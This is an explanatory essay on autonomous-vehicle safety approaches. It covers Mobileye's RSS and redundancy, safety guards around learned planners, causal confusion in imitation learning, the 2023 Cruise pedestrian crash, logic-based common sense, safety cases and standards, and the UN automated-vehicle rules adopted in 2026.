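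RSS also gives little protection at a stopped school bus. Its rule about hidden areas applies, since a child could be behind the bus. But in an example with a parked bus, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a passing car need not slow down very much, because it may assume that nobody will cut in from behind the bus at speed. They allow the same assumption about a hidden pedestrian, although stop-arm laws exist because children getting off a bus may run out from behind it.

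Engineers could add a rule for stop arms, and RSS allows different assumptions for different places and priorities, but the rule would still depend on a trained detector. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that RSS and similar methods work on distances and speeds and were not designed to detect errors of meaning, such as a misunderstood direction or an imagined object. Flooded roads and closed freeway ramps pose a similar problem, because the danger is not another road user at a measurable distance.

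### Sensing everything twice

Mobileye guards against perception errors through redundancy, so that at least two independent systems can detect any given object. Suppose each system misses something dangerous once every 32,000 hours. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Developers can check a rate of one in 32,000 with a realistic amount of data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that their approach reduces the recordings needed from a billion hours to around 100,000. They also claim that companies can run the checks on stored data, because what the sensors record depends little on how the car drives.

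This argument assumes that the two systems' misses are unrelated. If only one miss in a thousand has a cause that affects both systems, such as heavy spray, they will fail together about once in 32 million hours, or about 30 times the target rate. Showing that shared causes are rarer than that requires far more data than testing each system alone. Redundancy also helps more with finding objects than with interpreting them. Radar can confirm that a large vehicle is ahead, but it can't detect whether the vehicle's red lights are flashing.

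### Putting the rules around a learned planner

Written rules can form a safety envelope around a learned planner rather than replace it. This keeps the network's skill in ordinary traffic and, unlike a penalty in training, applies the rules every time.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, measured the effect of such an envelope in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They took a strong end-to-end model called TFv6 and left its weights unchanged. Their "guard" uses the objects, map and planned path that the network already produces, together with radar measurements, and applies five rules:

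- don't drive into anything on the planned path;
- keep to the speed limit;
- stop for red lights;
- yield to pedestrians;
- don't steer too sharply for the speed.

Each rule sets a limit on acceleration or steering. The first rule uses a stopping-distance formula similar to the one in RSS. If the network's command is within all the limits, the guard doesn't change it. Otherwise, the guard substitutes the nearest command that satisfies them. Engineers can trace every correction to the rule that caused it.

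The researchers used 100 pairs of short routes, each pair with the same road and the same hazard. One route in each pair had familiar objects and layouts, and the other had unfamiliar ones. The model drove every route three times. These are the results on the unfamiliar routes:

| Share of runs | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without a serious fault | 70.7% | 81.3% |
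| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with another vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

In one case, TFv6 headed for a wall painted to look like open road. The camera system did not recognise the wall, but radar detected something solid, so the guard stopped the car. This is good evidence for the central claim made by supporters of written rules, since the guard worked without the car having been trained on painted walls or having crashed into one.

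The percentages reflect small counts. With 300 runs, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9, and vehicle collisions only from 14 to 10. The figures for TFv6 alone also come from a public leaderboard, so differences between the two sets of runs may account for some of the change. The guard reduced the share of successful runs from 93.3% to 92.3% on familiar routes, and from 99.0% to 94.8% on a second benchmark of mostly familiar scenes.

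The closest measure here of the guard's effect on traffic is the increase in slow driving. The guard can only restrict what the car does, so each intervention slows the car down. Timeouts, where the car fails to finish its route in time, rose by between 5 and 8 percentage points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as completely different outcomes. A crash is worse than a delay, but real cars that keep stopping would hold up buses and ambulances, and other drivers would take risks to get past them.

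The guard also relies on TFv6 for information about traffic lights, so if the network doesn't detect a red light, the rule about red lights won't apply. The guard cannot find a better route either, so when TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, no permitted command remained and the car stopped.

Some designs therefore add a second planner to get the car moving again. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a verifier checks the main planner's proposals, and a recovery planner takes over if none passes. *Argus* (2025) describes a similar system for end-to-end models, in which a monitor looks for hazards and hands control to a backup that uses a simple formula for following the car in front. Such a backup is easier to analyse than a neural network. The older "Simplex" arrangement uses the same idea, pairing an unverified high-performance controller with a more limited, verified one. However, if the recovery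 planner must drive around a complicated obstruction, developers may have to train it too, and would then face the original problem again.

### Mobileye's mixture of rules and learning

Mobileye combines the two approaches in its products. According to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the company divides driving between a "Fast Think" layer, which handles steering, braking and immediate safety dozens of times a second, and a "Slow Think" layer. It trains its planning in simulation, and its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, says it can run a billion simulated hours overnight. Mobileye also describes a "Primary Guardian Fallback" design for its production system. The name suggests a main system, a checker and a backup, much like the research designs above.

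The Volkswagen ID. Buzz AD, a self-driving van, uses a Mobileye system whose driving policy is based on RSS, as Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* reported. In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) said that vehicles with its technology held more than 60% of Germany's valid permits for Level 4 testing. TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, spent a year auditing Mobileye's organisation, policies and procedures for managing safety, and in March 2026 recommended its safety management system as meeting the relevant requirements of an EU regulation. Neither the permits nor the audit shows how many crashes RSS prevents on real roads, or how its following distances affect traffic.

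RSS's inventors have long doubted that a company can reach very high safety by training one large network on more and more driving data. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua constructed cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than a system built from meaningful parts. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they offered a mathematical reason why rare situations are so hard to learn.

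Ordinary scenes often have several acceptable responses, but a recording contains only the one that the driver chose. Each such example therefore pushes the network's weights in a partly random direction. Let p be the probability of a rare situation, T the number of training steps and d the number of dimensions in the input. The useful signal about the rare situation grows in proportion to pT, while the random pushes add up to about √(T/d). The signal is large enough to learn from only when

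T ≥ 1/(d·p²), roughly.

A situation ten times rarer therefore needs about a hundred times as much training. The researchers derived this for a deliberately simple network with one hidden layer, and they suspect, but have not proved, that deeper networks do worse. The result is compatible with Waymo's scaling results, because average performance can improve while the rarest cases barely change.

Mobileye's proposed solution is still a form of learning. *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. Because this scene is rare, a car could fail every time it met it and still have a good average record. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore want training to reduce the error on the worst type of situation instead of the average error over all driving.

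An AI agent called Meteor looks for those situations. It examines the driving model's errors on recorded data and proposes an explanation, such as that the model often fails to recognise people whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, or generates artificial ones, and tests whether the model fails on them too. Scenes where it fails are added to the training data. This finds mistakes before a Mobileye car makes them in traffic, but Mobileye has not reported how much it reduces them. Even the leading advocates of written rules depend heavily on learning, because the formula can keep a car from hitting a fallen motorcyclist only if the perception system has detected the motorcyclist.

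## The case for common-sense and causal reasoning

A driver who has never seen a motorcyclist lying in the road can still work out what to do by inferring that the rider has fallen, may be hurt and can't get out of the way, and that other people may run into the road to help. Mobileye hopes to teach cars the right response by finding or generating more scenes of this kind. Advocates of common-sense reasoning think this will never be enough, because cars will keep meeting situations that those scenes don't cover. They want the car to infer causes and consequences as the driver does.

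### The argument from endless surprises

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this argument since at least 2016, and repeated it in August 2023 in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*. Steve Shwartz, an AI researcher and entrepreneur (not Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz), made a similar case in The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, published in 2021. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is another well-known advocate of this view. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

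1. Unfamiliar situations on the road never run out.
2. People handle them by inferring what caused what they see and what is likely to happen next.
3. A system that learns patterns from examples does not gain this ability.
4. More driving data alone will therefore not make a car safe.

Shwartz illustrates the second premise with a ball rolling into the street. Drivers look out for a child chasing it, even though their driving lessons never covered this. Marcus's example is a parade. A person who has seen few parades can still see the crowd and decide to wait, while a trained system may mishandle a crowd that doesn't resemble the individual pedestrians in its data. He says machine learning works well only to the extent that the real world resembles the training set.

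The first premise is hard to assess because nobody knows how many surprises need a response that the car would not have produced anyway. Shwartz suggests that if each of the world's 1.4 billion drivers has one unusual story, there could be 1.4 billion edge cases, far too many to list. But different stories can call for much the same response, whether the object in the lane is a mattress, a ladder or a dead deer.

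The case for common-sense reasoning also depends on where the car drives. Shwartz accepts that a slow shuttle on a corporate campus will meet few surprises and do little harm when it does. He expects robotaxis on selected city streets to meet more, and cars that can go anywhere to meet the most. His conclusion is therefore much stronger for a Level 5 car than for a Level 4 robotaxi.

Marcus made a more immediate prediction soon after California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, and Waymo to operate across San Francisco at all hours. Within days of the decision, one driverless car got stuck in concrete and ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their operators. Marcus called the expansion "an accident (or series of accidents) waiting to happen". Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian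 along a San Francisco street, and the state suspended the company's driverless permit.

Later developments have weakened Marcus's argument. Waymo gained from the same decision, and it reached its 200 million driverless miles largely through the methods he doubted. This shows that a company can run a large driverless service without first solving the general problem of common sense. It doesn't show that driverless cars eventually stop encountering surprises, since Waymo chooses where its cars operate and they still passed stopped school buses.

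Marcus also wrote in 2023 that there were no truly self-driving cars yet, because each one had either a safety driver or a remote human who could help. Waymo still uses remote assistants, so by his definition this remains true. But the human's judgment is not always better than the car's. In the Austin school bus incident, the car sent the right question to a person, who answered it incorrectly.

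### What makes an inference causal

Driving logs record which events occur together. A causal claim goes further and states what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) compare two imagined driving models that use the same kind of network and learn from the same recordings. Model A sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driving well, but only Model B drives well on the road. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

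In symbols, imitation learning estimates

P(brake | light on),

the share of moments with the light on in which the driver was braking. The causal question is about

P(brake | do(light on)),

the share of moments in which the driver would brake if an engineer switched the light on by hand. The first probability is high. The second is just the driver's usual rate of braking, because the light has no influence on the driver.

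A hypothetical example shows how a model can score well by relying on the wrong cue. Suppose the driver is braking in 10% of recorded moments and, once braking, continues into the next moment 90% of the time. A model that brakes if and only if the brake light is already on will match the driver in 98% of moments, missing only those when the driver starts or stops braking. If this model drives a car, it will never start to brake, because the light it relies on comes on only after the car brakes.

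The true cause of the braking is usually something on the road, such as a pedestrian. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the expert brake and the light come on. The two therefore occur together in the recordings, even though the light has no effect.

The second causal question a planner has to answer is what the car's own action will cause. A recording might show a driver safely speeding up as a pedestrian leaves the lane, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the pedestrian had turned back. This limitation also caused the rear-end collisions in Waymo's replayed traffic, because the recorded cars couldn't react to anything the original driver hadn't done.

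### When more information makes driving worse

The dashboard example implies that giving a model more information can make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simple control tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In one version of each task, the model could also see the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical.

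The models that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that did not, or never did. In Pong, the model that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves more accurately on demonstrations it had not trained on, yet it played worse. It could predict well by repeating the last move, which is often right while the expert is playing but useless once the model has to choose its own moves.

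For driving, de Haan and colleagues relied on an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two models with the same design learned to drive from an overhead view, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| | With recent positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
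| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The model with more information predicted the recordings better but drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The size of the collision gap is uncertain because the counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.7 around the figure of 6.5. De Haan and colleagues later offered causal confusion as an explanation for the difference, which Wang and colleagues had not done. The explanation fits, but the driving experiment did not test it directly.

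ChauffeurNet's developers saw similar symptoms and responded by hiding the car's past motion from the network during part of its training. De Haan and colleagues also cite a later study by Felipe Codevilla and others that confirmed causal confusion in realistic driving settings. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2025, including *GABRIL*, which uses records of human gaze. These studies don't establish how often the much larger models in today's robotaxis take such shortcuts. But accurate predictions on recorded drives can't rule shortcuts out, because a shortcut can make those predictions more accurate.

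De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts from the premise that the recordings can't show which inputs matter. If a scene has n separate features, each may or may not influence the expert, so there are 2ⁿ possible explanations of the expert's behavior. Their version of Pong had 30 features, which gives about a billion explanations. They trained one network that could act on any of these explanations by ignoring the features that explanation ruled out.

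The researchers then tried two ways of finding the right explanation. In the first, they let the network act on different explanations and recorded its score with each one. They used a simple statistical model to estimate how much each feature helped, so they didn't have to try every combination. In the second, they found situations where the explanations led to different actions and asked an expert what to do in those.

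Acting and keeping score worked better. On the hill and hopping-robot tasks, it found the true causes after tens of attempts. A rival method that learns to match whole demonstrations needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on the robot. In Pong, acting and keeping score correctly identified the ball and paddles as causes and ignored the added symbol. Asking an expert worked on the two simpler tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, but failed on the Atari games.

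The researchers did not test their remedy on driving. It also relies on separating a scene into distinct features, which is much harder for traffic than for a ball and two paddles. On the hill task, the remedy did worse when they deliberately mixed the features.

The experiment only partly supports the hope that causal reasoning can let a car learn without failing. The successful remedy had the system act on faulty explanations and perform badly, which is harmless in Pong and could be harmless in a driving simulator. This is much like the reinforcement learning that Waymo already uses. The causal view adds a more efficient way to choose which mistakes to make, and a reason to distrust any model that has learned only from observation.

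### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise crash shows the harm a missing inference can cause on a real street. Cruise (2024) filed a public copy of an investigation that included a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy the company had hired. Stanford CIS (2024) cautioned that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024) combined its timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew harsher conclusions.

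At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. Moments later, a pedestrian began crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, entered the Nissan's lane and stopped there because of oncoming traffic. In the table, time zero is the moment the Cruise car hit her.

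| Seconds | What happened | What the software inferred | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crossed the car's lane | She would be gone before the car arrived | Accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's converged | Nothing about a collision between them | Kept accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | Neither would enter the car's path | Held its speed at about 17.6 mph |
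| −0.78 | She landed in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | It was tracking her only intermittently | Sped up slightly |
| −0.25 | She lay directly ahead | Something occupied the road | Began to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | A side impact | Braked to a stop after running over her |
| +1.83 | She was under the car | It had not yet reached an acceptable stopping place | Moved off, dragging her about 20 feet |

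Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The sensors detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact, and the car tracked her consistently until after the Nissan hit her. A camera also captured that collision.

The first missing inference was that a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian could put somebody in the Cruise car's lane. The software checked whether either of them would cross the car's path, but when planning that path it didn't consider that they might hit each other. A person who saw the two about to collide could make that inference and slow down.

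It is less clear that a human would have done so in time. Exponent allowed two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The pedestrian was in front of the Cruise car 2.9 seconds after the Nissan struck her, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

A computer has no such delay. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before contact. That gave the software 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her to recognise the danger. Yet Exponent also wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact. These statements are hard to reconcile, and Koopman reasonably concludes that the car had time to stop.

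The car had no time limit for the second inference it failed to make, that the pedestrian was probably in front of it or underneath it. She had just been hit a few feet away, the car had lost track of her, and it had then hit something. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The Cruise car moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

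The reason the car moved is awkward for advocates of written rules. According to Cruise's filing, a collision protocol chose the car's response partly from the location of the impact. Just before contact, the lidar sensors that the protocol relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the system placed her at the side of the car. The protocol prescribed an emergency stop for a frontal impact but allowed the car to pull over after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled map edge led the software to look for a better place to stop.

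The car made this second movement even though its protocol treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the cause was not a failure to recognise a person. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, and the system briefly detected them but didn't track them. The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds, which its software treated as a sign of a mechanical problem.

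The crash is good evidence that a car can sense the relevant facts and still fail to connect them, but it is weaker evidence that only common sense could have prevented the harm, because two simple rules would have helped. California law already requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane. A rule to stay still after hitting what might be a person, until a human had checked, would have prevented the dragging. Koopman recommends a similar rule.

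Advocates of common sense can reply that such rules are easy to write afterwards. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive called the crash an edge case. Engineers who dismiss an event like this are unlikely to have written a rule for it. But they could have decided that a car should not move after hitting somebody without foreseeing a pedestrian flying off a Nissan. They needed only to consider what might be true if the car misperceived a collision.

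### Common sense as a logic program

One way to give a car such knowledge is to write it down in a form that software can reason with. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses machine learning for perception and answer set programming for driving decisions. Answer set programming is a kind of logic programming suited to rules that usually hold but have exceptions, such as the standard example that birds fly unless they are penguins. A driving example is that a moving car has someone inside it unless it is a robotaxi.

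The system first uses trained vision software to turn each scene into a list of facts, such as the car's speed and lane, the colour of the traffic light and the position of every object. It then applies its rules to these facts and to the car's immediate goal, such as turning right. Finally, it chooses an action, such as braking or changing lane, and prints the chain of rules that led to it.

Each action has reasons for taking it and exceptions that forbid it. For example, the program may move to the left lane to get around an obstacle, but not if that lane is occupied. The researchers needed only 35 rules for their catalogue, which they took as a sign that people use few rules when they drive.

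The system can also catch some errors in perception. A small piece of tape can make a vision system read a 35 mph sign as 85. The program compares the detected limit with a reasonable speed for the surroundings and uses the lower one. Another rule lets a sensor that detects a barrier override a camera that has mistaken it for a lane marking. Both rules would work the first time the error occurred, which is the advantage that supporters of explicit reasoning claim.

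Kothawade and colleagues labelled the objects by hand in scenes from KITTI, a collection of recorded street driving, and tried the program on them. In one scene it waited for a gap before merging, and in another it let pedestrians cross before turning right. It also reached the correct decision in every case they tried where a learned system had failed, but they do not say how many cases there were. They had also used KITTI in writing the rules, so these were not independent tests.

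Speed was a problem. On an ordinary laptop processor, the program took 0.4 seconds on average to make a decision in city scenes, and nearly 0.9 seconds at worst. The researchers planned to examine one image a second, and a car at 30 mph travels more than 13 metres in that time. Faster computers would help, but the program never controlled a moving car, even in simulation, so the experiments didn't test whether a series of its decisions would produce safe driving.

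Kothawade and colleagues claim that the decisions will always be correct if the rules and inputs are correct. This is true of almost any rule-based program, and both conditions are difficult to meet. In their printed explanation of a lane change, for example, the program concludes that the left lane is clear because there is "no evidence" of a car, bicycle or pedestrian in it. Logic programmers call this negation as failure, meaning that the program treats whatever it can't prove as false. If the camera misses a cyclist, the program may therefore decide that the lane is clear.

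A rule of this kind would not have saved the pedestrian in San Francisco, because the Cruise car had lost track of her. The program would have needed another rule, that people who disappear from view are still nearby. Logic programs can express this too. Kothawade and colleagues describe earlier work by Jakob Suchan, Mehul Bhatt and others on reasoning about a motorcycle after a car in front has hidden it. But somebody has to think of including such knowledge, as somebody did with the elephant in Waymo's simulator.

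The main difficulty with writing common sense down is that a handwritten program depends on people anticipating what knowledge will be needed, yet advocates argue that nobody can anticipate every situation. General rules do apply more widely than individual examples, and a few facts about hidden people could apply to thousands of scenes. But most of the 35 rules are much narrower, covering such things as when to turn at a T-junction, and would not help a car decide what to do at a parade.

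### Does safe driving need explicit reasoning?

A car can behave correctly without representing why its behaviour is correct. The guard that stopped TFv6 at the painted wall did not need a model of paint or deception. A network that slows down whenever a ball enters the street may protect the child following it without modelling the child's motives. Slowing for an empty pushchair rolling off the pavement is a harder test, since the network may never have seen this happen, though a person would find it just as alarming.

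People don't deliberate over most of their driving either. In the studies that Exponent cites, attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, which leaves little time for a chain of reasoning. They respond faster when experience has prepared them for what might happen. Much of what Marcus and Shwartz call common sense may be this kind of learned readiness, which people can put into words only afterwards.

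The case for explicit reasoning is therefore strongest when there is time to use it. At Marcus's parade, on a flooded road or just after a collision, a car can stop, if it is safe to do so, and work out what to do or ask for help. When a pedestrian is thrown into the lane three seconds ahead, the car must respond immediately, and a network trained on simulated crashes may be better suited to that than a program that takes half a second to choose an action.

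Fast driving habits still depend on knowledge that people acquire outside the car. A teenager starting driving lessons already knows that children chase balls and that injured people may not be able to move. A network trained only on driving logs must learn this from the traffic in those logs, which contain the fewest examples of the situations where such knowledge matters most.

Large models trained on text, images and video from far beyond the road may supply some of that knowledge. In a 2021 essay in The Gradient, Shwartz wrote that nobody knew how to build common-sense reasoning into computers. That claim is much harder to defend now that language models can explain why a ball in the street suggests a child. These models also weaken the third premise, because a car that uses one no longer learns only from examples of driving. Waymo's vision-language adviser and Nvidia's Alpamayo are both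 attempts to apply this broader knowledge to driving.

In 2023, Marcus compared driverless cars to large language models and said that both depended too much on what their data happened to include and too little on reasoning. If he is right, pretraining will not eliminate failures, but they will occur in stranger situations. Pretraining could still be very valuable, since a car can be safer than human drivers without understanding everything.

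A model can also contain the right knowledge without using it to drive. Its written reasoning might mention that a child could follow the ball, while the car's path depends on something else in the picture, much as the imagined car braked in response to its own dashboard light. Recordings of good driving can't rule this out. Engineers would have to remove the ball, or change what the model has written about it, and see whether the car still slows down.

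## The case for arguing safety before release

Long before a car carries a passenger, engineers can take the ball out of a scene and see whether the car still slows down. Safety engineers think a company should have to do this kind of work before release and let outsiders examine the results. They want the company to work out how the car could hurt someone, explain in advance why the remaining risk is acceptable, and support that explanation with evidence. This matters more to them than whether the car runs on rules, learned habits or common sense.

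Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is the best-known advocate of this view. Another advocate is Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot who has advised NHTSA. She argues that automated driving moves human error from drivers to the people who write the software.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman accepts that collecting data and fixing faults as they appeared may have been enough while fleets were small. Early aviation worked that way too. But he argues that flying would never have become as safe as it is "by waiting for planes to crash before we fixed problems". He credits its safety to proactive work, industry safety standards and independent checks.

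Makers of large airliners must sort possible failures by severity and show that any failure capable of destroying the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. They can't test-fly an aircraft for a billion hours before release, so they rely on analysing the design and testing its parts. Aviation also learns a great deal from crashes and near misses, and because the maker has already written down why the aircraft should be safe, investigators can find out which part of the reasoning was wrong.

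### Finding hazards before they happen

Koopman defines an edge case as a situation missing from the training data, even if it looks ordinary to a person. Heavy parkas are an edge case for a system trained only in summer. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included no rain or construction zones.

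Familiar things can also combine in unfamiliar ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

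Adding more data is a slow way to find the worst cases. Koopman compares it to learning the payouts of a lottery from a million tickets, which probably won't include a single million-dollar prize. Severe crashes, which matter most, are similarly rare per mile.

Engineers can find some of these gaps without waiting for a car to meet them, for example by comparing the clothing in their recordings with what people wear in each season. Hazard analysis goes further by starting from the harm and working backwards. A widely used method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts take each instruction in a system and consider four ways in which it could become unsafe. For the instruction "stay stopped" at a school bus, they would get:

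- The car never receives the instruction and drives past the bus.
- It receives the instruction when there is no need, and blocks the road behind a parked bus.
- It receives the instruction too late and stops beyond the arm.
- The instruction ends too soon, and the car sets off while children are crossing.

The last entry describes the fault that led to Waymo's recall. The analysts would then list everything that could end the instruction early, such as a feature for clearing the way or a wrong answer from a remote assistant. They could do all this before any car had passed a bus.

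Hindsight makes the exercise look easier than it is. A real analysis has hundreds of entries, and engineers can't tell from the method which ones will cause trouble. They would also have to repeat parts of the analysis for each release, since Waymo's feature did no harm at school buses until the prediction software changed. Still, an engineer could have foreseen that something might make the car leave early and tested for that without guessing the exact cause.

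### Taking one claim apart

A safety case turns this analysis into an argument. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Austin without a driver". Nobody can test that directly, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. One branch might concern illegal passes of stopped school buses:

| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | What could be wrong |
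|---|---|---|
| The car detects the bus and its extended arm in time to stop | Detection rates by distance, lighting and weather | The local buses look different from those in the tests |
| It stops and stays stopped until the arm folds back | Closed-loop simulation and track tests with a real bus | Another feature overrides the stop |
| If unsure, it waits and gets the right answer from a person | Logs of past requests and tests of remote staff | The assistant has a poor view or answers too quickly |
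| New software does not undo any of this | The same tests, repeated for every release | The change affects something the tests leave out |
| The company notices if a car passes a bus anyway | Checks of fleet logs against police and bus-camera reports | The monitoring software misses the same arms as the car |

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column "defeaters" because any of them could defeat the argument. Engineers using Assurance 2.0, the method used in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), deliberately search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one.

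The case also has to explain how the sub-claims add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the car misses one extended arm in 1,000 and wrongly sets off at one stop in 10,000. It asks for help at 2% of stopped buses, and the assistant answers wrongly 1% of the time. The chance of an illegal pass at each bus is then about

0.001 + 0.0001 + (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0013,

or 130 illegal passes for every 100,000 stopped buses. Missed arms account for more than three-quarters of them, so perfecting the planner would barely help. The assistant's 1% error rate also needs scrutiny. If the company measured it on clear images, it could be far too low for the confusing ones that make cars ask for help.

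Whether 130 is acceptable is a separate question, and the maker should settle it before seeing the results. Otherwise it could choose a limit that the car happens to meet. It is harder to say how much evidence is needed to trust that a learned detector's measured error rate will hold on roads it has never seen.

Some parts of the argument apply to only one place. In its *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA gives as examples hazards on particular stretches of a route and the car's effect on local traffic. It also recommends doing much of the full-system testing on the route where the car will operate. A company that expands from Austin to another city can therefore reuse some of its argument but has to redo the rest.

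The safety case must also change after release. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, engineers use results from monitoring cars on the road to update the requirements, the test cases and the safety case. This resembles Waymo's learning loop, except that after an incident engineers have to find which claim was false and check everything else that depended on it, as well as retrain the car.

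### What the voluntary standards require

The car industry's established safety standard, ISO 26262, does not fit learned components well. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), companies following the standard analyse hazards, set safety goals, rate each hazard's severity, and trace every requirement to a test. But the standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and a trained detector that misses a stop arm hasn't malfunctioned in that sense. The detector also has no line of code that corresponds to the requirement "recognise a stop arm".

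ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault in the system, including harm from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for "triggering conditions" that expose a weakness, such as low sun behind a stop arm. They sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. If a known situation is hazardous, the maker must improve the system or keep the car out of it. Testing and analysis should find more of the unknown hazards. For a learned component, this means searching for conditions in which the network performs badly, even if its average score is excellent. No search can prove that it has found every hazard, so the maker has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

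UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is the closest to Koopman's own view, and he was its principal author. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists the subjects the case must cover, along with common mistakes, but it doesn't set a pass mark or a required number of test miles. For machine learning, the subjects include where the training data came from, what it leaves out, how the network handles unfamiliar input and what retraining might change. Companies must also define safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the case. For example, if illegal passes exceed the rate given in the case, the company knows its argument has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. An independent assessor checks the case.

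ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals most directly with what happens inside a learned component. It covers safety requirements for AI in road vehicles, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that it is safe enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the same kind of work in detail. Engineers write safety requirements for a dataset before collecting it, then check the dataset for gaps that could make the vehicle unsafe. They verify that the network meets its own requirements and, separately, validate that it does its job within the larger system. A stop-arm detector could pass the first check and fail the second, for instance if it recognises every arm but reports them too late for the vehicle to stop.

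None of these standards is law in itself. Companies follow them because customers, courts and regulators may want to know whether they did. In Europe, makers can use a network of ISO and UN standards to show that they comply with safety requirements, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026).

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, governments meeting in Geneva voted to make the safety case a legal requirement for automated vehicles. They adopted identical rules under two treaties, from 1958 and 1998, because the main car markets don't all belong to the same one. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty took part in the first vote and backed the rules unanimously. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add them to the 1998 treaty.

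The two versions have different legal force. Under the 1958 agreement, the rules become UN Regulation 185, and a vehicle approved in one participating country can go on sale in the others without further checks. Under the 1998 agreement, they become Global Technical Regulation 26. Governments that voted for it must put it through their own rule-making process, but they don't have to recognise each other's approvals.

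Regulation 185 was not yet in force in mid-November 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object by the end of January 2027, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to start applying it when it takes effect.

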